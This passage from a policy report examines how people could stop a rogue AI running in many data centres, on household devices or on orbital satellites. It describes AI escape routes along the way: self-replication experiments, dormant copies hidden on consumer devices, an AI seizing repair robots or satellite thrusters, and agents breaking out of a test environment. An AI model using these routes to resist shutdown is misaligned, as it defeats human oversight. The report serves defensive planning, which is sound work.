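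Robots also give people back some physical access. A robot that can replace a module can also remove it and leave the slot empty, provided its operators can still command it. Turyshev wants customers' software to have no way of moving the robots. An AI that took control of them could repair its own hardware and prevent anyone else from using them to unplug it.

### Refusing replacements

Forethought expects the owners of orbital data centres to launch new satellites to make up for losses, rather than use repair robots. This could keep an AI running indefinitely, as long as the new satellites received its weights and somebody kept building and launching them.

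People could cut off the AI's supplies at several points. Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only rocket likely to make large orbital data centres affordable soon, and estimates that its rivals are three to five years behind. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, must approve launches from American sites, and chipmakers could refuse to sell chips.

Refusal, like an expiring licence, works even when nobody can send commands to the satellite, but it takes years. It suits a fleet that people want to phase out, and it could keep a dangerous fleet from growing while they try a faster method.

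Existing launch limits would not stop replacement hardware from reaching orbit. The FAA's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought equates to about 0.5 gigawatts of new computing. Replacing 9 percent of a 1-gigawatt fleet each year would take about 26 launches. The FAA would have to refuse those particular launches, and to identify them it would need to know what was on board.

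Suppliers may also be unwilling to withhold replacements. SpaceX owns both Starship and an AI company, so it could have to refuse to launch its own satellites. A fleet owner refused a launch in one country might find one in another, although China's nearest equivalent to Starship is not due to fly before 2030. For a data centre on the ground in an unfriendly state, withholding replacements mostly means export controls, which chip smugglers have already evaded.

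Cutting off replacement parts also depends on people being able to refuse to supply them. If AI systems ran the chip factories, the rocket plants and the launch sites, an AI in orbit might get its replacements without anyone's consent. AI-run chip production is a long way off, and Turyshev calls making chips in orbit "an extremely ambitious separate industry". Ordering parts is much easier to automate. A company could let software reorder them whenever stocks ran low, and a supplier could let software accept the orders. The staff who packed the parts could still refuse to send them, but they might not know they had a reason to.

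## What happens to shutdown when copies run in many places?

People with physical access to one site can stop the copies running there by cutting off power, cooling or spare parts, but this doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. If the weights are also stored at another site, somebody can load them onto other chips, and the new copy will be exactly as capable as the one that stopped. It will lack only what the stopped copy had in working memory and had not saved.

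### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 were an unplanned test of whether destroying a data center stops the work done there. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones hit two Amazon sites in the Emirates directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

Amazon groups neighbouring data centres into regions, and customers who keep copies in two of a region's data centres expect to survive the loss of either one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that these plans failed when several sites were lost at once, causing massive outages in Amazon's core services. Customers who ran everything in the Gulf lost service. Amazon told them to restore from remote backups and redirect traffic to regions such as Europe, the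 United States or Asia. CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* reported that customers' workloads were already moving. Two months after the strikes, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

Some workloads in the region damaged by the strikes kept running normally, according to an Amazon update quoted by Tom's Hardware. A customer with a backup abroad could also start again there.

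Fortune (2026) contrasted this localised disruption with earlier Amazon outages, in which software problems interrupted services worldwide. A fault in shared software can affect every site that relies on it, not just the one building that a drone damages. Anyone trying to stop an AI at many sites would probably achieve more by using a control that the sites share than by going to each building.

The Gulf attacks were an easy test of whether workloads could restart elsewhere, because Amazon was helping its customers move and nobody was trying to stop the workloads from restarting. A large AI model would also need spare AI chips at the new site, which may be hard to find at short notice.

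### Who controls the copies

When one company runs its model in many data centres, it knows where all the copies are and can stop them with one order. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from all users worldwide. Shutdown may still fail if the company is unwilling to give the order, or if an AI agent has taken over the system that would carry it.

Cloud customers who each run their own copy are harder to coordinate, but the cloud company can switch off the servers they rent, so few companies and governments need to be persuaded. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found 101 public cloud regions with GPUs. They were in only 30 countries, and 49 of them were in China and the United States. It is difficult for the cloud company to know which customers are running the dangerous model, and if it can't tell, it has to switch off harmless customers' servers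 as well.

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because deleting the file from a website doesn't affect the copies that people have already downloaded. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. Most users would probably stop running a model that proved dangerous, but a warning would have to reach all of them, and some would ignore it. Barnett and colleagues mention models designed to run only on particular hardware, which would make a copy useless elsewhere. They rate this idea's readiness as low, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype.

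Copies that a thief or the AI itself has placed on unknown machines are the hardest to stop. There is no list of these copies, and the owners of the machines may not know they are running an AI. A thief knows about the copies but does not want to help shut them down.

### One key or a hundred owners

Suppose each attempt to stop a site works with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of stopping all n sites is then p<sup>n</sup>. If each attempt is 99 percent reliable, the chance of stopping all 100 sites is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, each attempt would need to be about 99.99 percent reliable.

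| Reliability of each attempt | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance of stopping every copy depends on the number of independent controllers, meaning people or bodies whose separate consent or defeat is needed to stop some share of the copies. There may be far fewer controllers than machines, so a million satellites could be easier to stop than a hundred data centres. If the million satellites that SpaceX hopes to launch all obeyed one signing key, and the keyholders had a 99 percent chance of sending a valid stop command, the chance of stopping the whole fleet would also be 99 percent, ignoring faults on individual satellites. If a hundred data centres had separate owners, each with an independent 99 percent chance of complying, the chance of stopping them all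 would be only 37 percent.

If one satellite in 10,000 had a power switch that stuck closed, 100 would keep running in a fleet of a million. But the operator would know which satellites had not reported a shutdown and could try another method on them, whereas an owner who refuses to stop a data centre may refuse every time.

In both examples, 1 percent of the sites or satellites keep running on average. With a hundred owners, this usually means at most two sites, whereas a single key either stops every satellite or leaves the whole fleet running. The single key is better if one surviving copy could spread again, because one holdout among the hundred owners would then undo the shutdown. A hundred owners are safer if the harm depends on how much computing the AI has, because they will almost certainly not all fail at once.

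The number of independent controllers can differ from the number of owners. A hundred companies in one country may all obey the same court order, which makes them more like a single controller, but one company with a hundred sites may need the consent of a local manager or government at each. If the governments of the 30 countries that Gomes mentions each had an independent 99 percent chance of acting, the chance that all of them would act would be about 74 percent. Real governments would probably be less reliable, and less independent, since many would wait to see what the others did.

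### Evidence that models can copy themselves

An AI can spread without help only if it can obtain its weights, get into another machine and run there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on skills like these, including buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks for financial services. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 such tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. AISI still considered them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The UK government added that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

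In May, Euronews (2026) reported an experiment in which a model copied itself from one computer to the next. Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that needs only one powerful graphics chip, got onto four computers, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took one prompt and 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the experiment after three stages, while the last copy was still working. Over repeated tests, the model succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. If each copy tried four machines, it would produce 1.3 new copies on average, which may be enough for the model to spread.

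Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that AI self-replication was an immediate threat. Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is strong for the largest models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) puts some of them at more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit connection and would fill the memory of more than 60 H100 chips. The Qwen model's 27 billion parameters would take less than four minutes to send over the same connection.

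Small models may soon be able to spread without a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, with cheap household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens in mind. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test. Nolan reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

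Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the AI to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. So the experiment doesn't show that a model could get through a well-defended network, or that it would try to without being told. But many household devices are poorly defended, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 also got into a real company's systems, which presumably had passwords.

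Zhou and Freeman expect an AI on household devices to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Suppose it doubles every three days, and defenders clear a fixed share of the infected devices after each doubling. They must clear more than half each time for the number to fall. If they clear 90 percent each time, a million infected devices will fall to fewer than one after nine rounds, or 27 days. If they stop with 100 devices still infected, the AI will be back on a million about 40 days later.

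### Finding the copies

Defenders must find a device before they can clear it. Barnett and colleagues describe a pessimistic case in which many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

An AI's internet address may lead to its hardware or to another hijacked computer that is relaying its messages. Barnett and colleagues suggest that investigators could also search online for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text a model produces. But the software that runs the model usually adds the watermark, so whoever controls a copy may be able to turn it off. Watermarks also would not reveal a copy that produces no public text.

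Other measures would make it harder for an AI to spread even if nobody knew where it was. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, so that an AI could not easily earn money or rent more chips. Governments could also pay experts to look for security holes before an AI finds them, and ask the public not to help rogue AIs. These measures would not stop a copy that was already running on a stolen machine.

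Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to inspecting and monitoring data centres, but give the monitoring of consumer computers a low readiness rating. They want AI chips concentrated in a small number of registered data centres before an emergency. Expiring licences could stop chips that nobody had found, but TV boxes don't have such licences.

Even identifying the source of an attack may take time. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identified attribution as a key need.

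### Three last resorts

If authorities can't find the copies, they could try something that affects every computer over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three such options. Vermeer chose options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. The study assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

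**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics below. Near its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the construction of large data centres may shield them well. A computer in such a building might survive even if the electricity grid around it failed.

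The pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The loss of electricity could also hurt people more than the AI, particularly if the AI had shielded robots or backups. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a known site or region would be better where possible.

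**Shutting down the internet.** This would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate, but they would keep running. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling one another where to send traffic. This could make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
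- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this might be more practical. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
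- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, counting planned ones, as well as private and satellite links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection infeasible.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power plants and factories. People would also have to track down the remaining copies without the internet.

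Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tools for fighting a rogue AI, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. The hunter/killer would have the advantage of running in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to stolen devices.

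These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but they would be hard to control. Strict limits on a hunter might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but removing them might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer would like the vermin to have a kill switch, but the rogue AI could find it and use it against them. The vermin would also have spread to many unknown machines, so stopping them afterwards could be as hard as stopping the original AI.

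Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, starting with AI tools and keeping the pulse as a last resort, but he doubts that even that would be enough. He mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that nobody has to rely on a measure that one country can take alone. An agreement made in advance could get many independent controllers to act on one decision.

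### "Extremely costly" or "impossible"

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". The first kind requires a plan to contain the AI, eliminate it and recover. Such a plan can't help with the second kind, which people have to prevent by making their infrastructure harder for an AI to take over.

For the costly incidents, he describes three classes of response, which depend largely on how far the AI has spread:

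| Class | What authorities would shut down | When it might suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | The AI is still in one data centre |
| 1 | Groups of AI chips, cloud regions or parts of the network | The AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and production | Lesser measures have failed and humanity is at risk |

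Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between the first two classes. An AI that has escaped one data centre has probably reached many, so authorities are unlikely to need to shut down only two or three. A Class 1 response may also fail if the AI has moved onto consumer devices. He describes a "swarm" of copies that are individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate because there are so many. A Class 2 response could stop more copies, but it might cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

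A copy can survive without running. An AI could leave pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once the authorities relax their restrictions. Until then, a search for unusual activity might find nothing, because there would be almost none. Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure way to deal with this is to keep some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment would also give nearly complete confidence, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do that unless the damage has already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

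The best time to act is what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has set up copies elsewhere. During this window, the AI still depends on chips and networks that people can identify, and physical access to them can still end the incident. Governments may hesitate to shut down a network or a group of data centres on early evidence, because the shutdown would do harm. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies to withstand a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one in time.

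## What could be done about an AI data centre in orbit?

An orbital data centre is easy to find but hard to reach. People who want to stop it have to cut its communications, attack it, or get its operator to shut it down.

### What is in orbit and what is planned

Very little AI runs in space so far. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers* describes a 450-kilogram successor due in January 2027, the first to run jobs for paying customers. It will have about 8 kilowatts of power, enough for half a dozen H100s. Starcloud then plans a 3-tonne satellite with 200 kilowatts, and eventually a fleet of 88,000 satellites.

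China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its TPU chips on satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit. The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind, with up to a million satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies with such projects, five of them American.

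Forethought estimated in May 2026 that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. If SpaceX's Starship rocket stays roughly on schedule, they could match the cost of data centres on Earth within three to five years. They might then account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. The estimate does not account for AI transforming the economy first, which could bring the date forward.

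Others are more doubtful. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed Starmind, but the launch figures are hard to dismiss. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year needs thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared about 145 for Starship. Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX had warned investors its orbital computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable.

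Each Starmind satellite weighs 3 tonnes, so a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could launch at most 50 of them. Launching the full fleet of a million would take at least 20,000 flights, or about 138 years at the launch rate now approved. But a trained model may need only one server to run, so a single 200-kilowatt satellite could run a powerful AI long before orbit holds a meaningful share of the world's chips.

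### The Starmind authorisation

The US communications regulator, the FCC, conditionally approved Starmind on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the whole fleet by 2040. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX had asked the FCC to drop the deadlines and the bond of up to $5 million that most operators had to post. SpaceX does not have to post the bond, but it still has deadlines, with 14 years to finish instead of the nine in the older rules.

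Most of the satellites still have no settled end-of-life plan. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometres. Before using the other four, which start at 686 kilometres, the company must file a final plan. At most 199,880 satellites would fit in the two lower bands under SpaceX's layout, so at least 80 percent of a full fleet would have to fly higher.

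The FCC normally requires dead satellites at these heights to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants permission to move some of them into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC has postponed its decision. A satellite in a disposal orbit still gets sunlight. Operators normally drain a satellite's batteries when they retire it, but if an AI controlled the satellite and prevented this, the onboard computers could keep running.

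SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in a letter of May 29 that Starmind's satellites will mainly use lasers to communicate with one another and with SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Radio is a backup for when the lasers fail, and SpaceX expects that no satellite will normally be using it. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC authorised only these backup and emergency radio links. SpaceX must not interfere with other users of the frequencies and must accept interference from them, so a stop command sent by radio would have no legal protection from interference.

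The accounts of the order in GeekRadar, EconoTimes, Smith and Canales don't mention any requirement that SpaceX be able to halt the computing. They describe conditions on radio, debris and deadlines. SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. A condition on halting AI would have been surprising, because the FCC treated the environment, astronomy and the commercial prospects of orbital computing as outside its job.

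### What the law requires

Satellites are subject to national law. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their companies do in space and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The United States could therefore order SpaceX to shut down a Starmind satellite, much as it could order a company to shut down a data centre in Texas. Only China has the same authority over Three-Body.

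This control is legal rather than technical, and the treaty does not require a satellite to have an off switch. The United States divides the supervision among several agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio, and the ocean and weather agency NOAA licenses cameras that photograph the Earth. None of these licences covers what a satellite computes.

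The closest existing rules to a kill-switch requirement concern radio. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates frequencies, requires satellites to carry devices for "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand". Section 25.207 of the FCC's rules similarly requires that satellites be able to stop transmitting, by means such as battery life, timers or ground commands.

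Both rules protect other users of the radio spectrum, and silencing a satellite's radio does not stop its computation. The ITU's definition of radio ends at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequency of the infrared light that Starmind's lasers use. A Starmind satellite that is working normally could compute at full power without emitting any radio signal, so an order to cease radio emissions would change nothing on board.

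Taking away SpaceX's radio licence could even make a shutdown harder. The company would lose the right to use the backup radio link, which it would need to send a stop command to a satellite whose lasers had failed.

### Orders, links and launches

The mildest option is for the government to order the operator to stop the satellites. If the operator obeys and its commands get through, the order could turn off the chips across the whole fleet within minutes without creating debris.

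The shutdown command should switch off only the payload, meaning the AI computers, and leave the steering working. SpaceX's satellites made an average of about 40 manoeuvres each in 2025. At that rate, a fleet of a million would make about 110,000 a day. If the satellites could no longer steer, they would soon endanger everything in nearby orbits.

If a stop command fails, people can still try to isolate the satellites. A laser link needs a working terminal at both ends, so SpaceX could cut it by turning its Starlink lasers away from a Starmind satellite, and an AI on board could not prevent this. The company would also have to ignore the backup radio. SpaceX told the FCC that this radio might carry the AI's results to users as well as commands, and its *Waiver Requests* explain that the same beams may carry both. As with any shared link, SpaceX would have to send the stop command before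 cutting the link.

SpaceX may soon be able to cut a competitor's satellites off from Starlink, even if the competitor objects. isstracker.pl's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* reports that Starcloud has bought more than 50 laser terminals, enough for at least 25 satellites, to send its data through Starlink. Starcloud's satellites might also have their own radios, however.

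A government acting without SpaceX would find it much harder to isolate the data centre. Starlink can bring data down through ground stations in many countries and through millions of customers' dishes, and each government can close only those on its own territory. Jamming the lasers is also difficult, because their beams are narrow and mostly run between satellites.

Isolation can be quick and cover a whole fleet. It prevents an AI from attacking computers on Earth or sending its weights there, but the chips keep computing and the satellites can still exchange data among themselves. The satellites may also lose the tracking data that helps them avoid collisions.

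Refusing to launch replacements would work slowly, as it would for any orbital fleet. If Starmind satellites last five years, a fleet of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year, or about 4,000 launches. Without replacements, the fleet would shrink by about a fifth each year.

### Bringing satellites down

An operator can also command its satellites to leave orbit. SpaceX's letter implies that this takes about three months for satellites below 600 kilometres. Each satellite will keep enough propellant in reserve to change its speed by at least 50 metres per second. At 550 kilometres, one braking burn of that size lowers the lowest point of the orbit by about 180 kilometres, and drag from the thicker air there then brings the satellite down. From 1,000 kilometres, the same burn would lower that point only to about 800 kilometres, where there is very little drag, so the higher satellites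 would need much more propellant.

The computers could keep running for most of those three months. Deorbiting is therefore mainly useful for destroying the stored weights after a shutdown, or for ending the computation on a satellite whose payload won't switch off. Deorbiting requires a working command path to the thrusters. Without one, a satellite at 550 to 585 kilometres would come down in 1.2 to 1.9 years, according to SpaceX. That is quick for its height, because the satellite's large, light solar panels increase its drag in the thin air.

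Deorbiting a fleet of 100,000 satellites in three months would mean about 1,100 re-entries a day. SpaceX has designed the satellites so that no surviving piece has more than 15 joules of energy, and it counts the risk to people on the ground as zero. The effect on the atmosphere is less certain. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, wants regulators to study it before approving fleets of this size.

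### Sending another spacecraft

In January 2022 the Chinese spacecraft Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite from geostationary orbit to a disposal orbit. The American company Northrop Grumman had already docked with two Intelsat satellites, in 2020 and 2021, with Intelsat's consent, to extend their working lives. So physical access in space is possible, at least at that height and with a target that doesn't move away.

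A visiting spacecraft could stop an orbital data centre without towing it, by turning its solar panels away from the Sun and waiting for the battery to run down. A battery designed for 35 minutes of shadow would last little longer than that at full load, although an AI could make it last longer by idling most of its chips. The spacecraft could also try to cut a power cable, but this might break something off.

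Neither would be easy if the AI controlled the satellite. It could fire the thrusters whenever another spacecraft came close, or use the reaction wheels to resist being turned. A Starmind satellite is 70 to 75 metres in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), and an approaching spacecraft would have to get past its panels without hitting them.

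The number of satellites is an even bigger obstacle. Geostationary satellites all circle above the equator, so a tug can drift from one to the next with little propellant. Starmind's satellites would circle in many planes that cross the equator at different places. Each shell in Starmind's lowest group would have 30 planes of 333 satellites. If the planes are evenly spaced, a tug moving directly from one to the next would need to change its speed by about 800 metres per second, 16 times the reserve that SpaceX plans for disposal.

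Some of the planes are much fuller, with 4,999 satellites in each. A tug could visit every satellite in one of these without changing planes, but at one satellite a week, this would take 96 years.

### Lasers and microwaves

A ground-based laser can interfere with a satellite. In 1997 the US Army aimed lasers at an old Air Force satellite about 420 kilometres up, and even a low-power laser overwhelmed its camera. An AI satellite can compute without a camera, but it needs sensors to tell which way it is pointing, and its laser terminals are also sensitive to light. A beam might therefore disorient it or interrupt its links for a while.

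Stopping the chips would take far more energy. A laser could overheat them by heating the radiators that carry away their waste heat. For a 200-kilowatt satellite, the beam might have to deliver a large fraction of 200 kilowatts to a target hundreds of kilometres away. No country has publicly demonstrated a laser that can do this, and a satellite in low orbit is in view from any one place for only about ten minutes at a time. Microwaves might burn out the electronics with less energy, but probably only from another spacecraft nearby, which would have to reach the satellites one by one.

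A beam that damages the control computer leaves a 3-tonne satellite that cannot steer. SpaceX calculates that a dead satellite below 600 kilometres has between a 1 in 3,800 and a 1 in 1,400 chance of hitting a large piece of debris on its way down. If all of the nearly 200,000 satellites planned for those heights failed at once, the same figures would give roughly 70 to 100 collisions, not counting any between the satellites themselves.

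### Missiles

China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from Earth. The missile takes minutes to arrive, but preparation can take much longer. The United States spent weeks modifying missiles and software for its 2008 shot.

The higher the target, the longer the debris stays in orbit. The American shot hit a satellite at about 250 kilometres, and nearly all the trackable pieces fell within months. Russia's test in 2021, at about 480 kilometres, produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station sheltered in their return capsules. China's test in 2007, at about 865 kilometres, left more than 3,000 trackable pieces, most of which were still in orbit over a decade later. Starmind's upper bands lie above and below that height.

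Missiles could stop an AI running on one satellite, or perhaps on a few dozen, but no country is likely to have enough of them to destroy a fleet of 100,000. Missile strikes also create debris. If 100 strikes each produced 1,500 trackable pieces, they would add 150,000 to the roughly 40,000 objects that surveillance networks were tracking in 2025. These fragments could break up other satellites and create more fragments, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome.

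Only a nuclear explosion could disable satellites in very large numbers. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres up in a test called Starfish Prime. Over the following months, radiation from the explosion disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A similar explosion today would also disable weather, navigation and communications satellites of every country. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits such explosions.

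The table compares the options. The times are rough, and those for the operator's own commands assume that the command path works.

| Option | Who could do it? | How many satellites? | When would the computing stop? | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the operator to stop | The state with jurisdiction | The whole fleet | Within minutes, if the operator obeys | None |
| Cut the links | The operator or the owner of the relay network | The whole fleet | It continues: this is isolation | None directly, but a higher risk of collisions |
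| Refuse launches | Launch regulators and rocket companies | Future ones only | After years, as satellites fail | None |
| Deorbit by command | The operator | The whole fleet, with enough propellant | By re-entry, after about three months from below 600 km | Little, if the satellites stay under control |
| Send a spacecraft | A few states and companies | One at a time | After weeks or months, mostly for the approach | None, unless they collide |
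| Laser or microwaves | A few states, if it works | One at a time | Unproven | A wreck that cannot steer |
| Missile | China, India, Russia, the United States | One per missile | On impact, after preparation | Hundreds or thousands of pieces |

### Does orbit put an AI beyond intervention?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in a 2026 essay that orbital data centres would take away the government's practical ability to intervene. On Earth, it can send in the National Guard or have the power company switch off a substation. Leicht sees only two choices for a data centre in orbit, both bad: shooting down the country's own satellites, or hoping that the company will still obey court orders. A government might then do too little about a dangerous AI, or destroy valuable satellites over a minor incident.

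He also expects power to move to fewer people. Today a county, a state or a foreign government has some influence over the data centres on its territory. If the data centres were in orbit, most of that influence would pass to federal regulators such as the FCC and the FAA, and to whoever controls the few launch sites.

Leicht proposes a remote kill switch, which governments would control and companies would have to install before launching enough chips to be dangerous. For the most cautious, he suggests a dead man's switch, so that a fleet couldn't escape control by cutting its communications. He warns that such a system would give whoever controls it enormous power, and wants the rules for using it settled in advance.

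The people who run the satellites remain on Earth, where the law applies to them, and the satellites are easy to see and destroy. Leicht concedes both points, writing that American satellites and companies would stay within the reach of American law, and that nobody can hide a data centre in space or put it in a bunker. How much this helps depends on whether the operator or the AI is disobeying.

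If an operator refuses to stop satellites that would obey its commands, authorities have strong legal options because the managers, money and control rooms are all on the ground. Police can enter a control room, and anyone with the signing keys and enough training can then halt the fleet without physical access to the chips.

This could still fail if the company moved its control room abroad, destroyed the keys or locked out everyone else. Leicht imagines a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence and stops responding to the government. Such a company might need to hold out for only a few days. A government could prepare by keeping its own keys and training its own operators. Shooting down satellites would add little against a large fleet, because destroying ten of 100,000 would leave the company with almost all its computing power.

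If an AI disobeys a cooperative operator, court orders are useless because the operator already wants to stop the AI. An ordinary stop command should work if the AI has no control over the satellite's bus. If it does have control, the operator can still refuse to connect to it.

Leicht doubts that ground stations provide lasting leverage, since the loss of one receiver only slows traffic until another takes over. That is a good argument if the operator is on the AI's side. Otherwise, the AI needs to find someone else with a suitable dish, or hack into one, after losing its usual means of communication. Isolating an AI may therefore be easier in orbit than in a building, which may have a second cable that people have overlooked. The operator would have to isolate the AI before it copied itself to the ground. Even then, an AI with control of the thrusters could still steer 3-tonne satellites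 into others.

Observing the satellites may be more useful for checking a shutdown than for destroying them. GeekRadar reports that astronomers worry about heat from orbiting computers interfering with infrared telescopes. The same heat could show whether the chips are running. A radiator at 60 °C gives off about four times as much heat as one at −40 °C, so a satellite whose chips had stopped should look much dimmer in the infrared. Observers could check this without trusting a report from the satellite or its operator, although an AI could hide some of its activity by computing slowly or turning its radiators away.

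If the operator and the AI both refuse to stop, neither reply helps much against a large fleet. Police might seize the control room and find that the satellites ignore commands, and there would be far too many satellites to shoot down. A dead man's switch could still work if it was built into the chips and somebody other than the operator held the keys. Leicht's argument for acting before launch is strongest in this case, because nobody can add such a switch to a chip that is already in orbit.

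Force might be enough for today's handful of satellites, but not for the 100,000 that SpaceX is supposed to have in orbit by 2035. There is still time to set conditions, because SpaceX has to return to the FCC before it can launch anything above 600 kilometres, where most of Starmind would fly. That filing is supposed to deal with debris, so Congress would probably have to give the FCC or another agency the authority to require an off switch.

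## Who would order a shutdown, and would anyone believe it?

An off switch only works if someone decides to use it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a warning about the company's agents and let them keep running, weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. That decision turned out badly, but shutting systems down at every alarm would also do damage.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

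Suppose an AI system might cause serious harm. Let p be the probability of the harm, H its size and C the cost of halting the system. Someone who only wants to keep expected losses low should halt it when

p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/H. If the method of halting works only with probability q, it removes only that share of the danger, and the threshold rises to C/(q × H).

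The table applies this to a fleet of satellites whose AI might do $100 billion of harm. The costs and success rates are invented for illustration.

| Method | Cost of halting | Chance that it works | Worth doing if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the AI computers for a day | $10 million | 90% | 0.01% |
| Keep them off for a month | $1 billion | 90% | 1.1% |
| Bring the whole fleet down | $40 billion | 90% | 44% |
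| Shoot the satellites down | $60 billion, with debris | 50% | 120%, so never |

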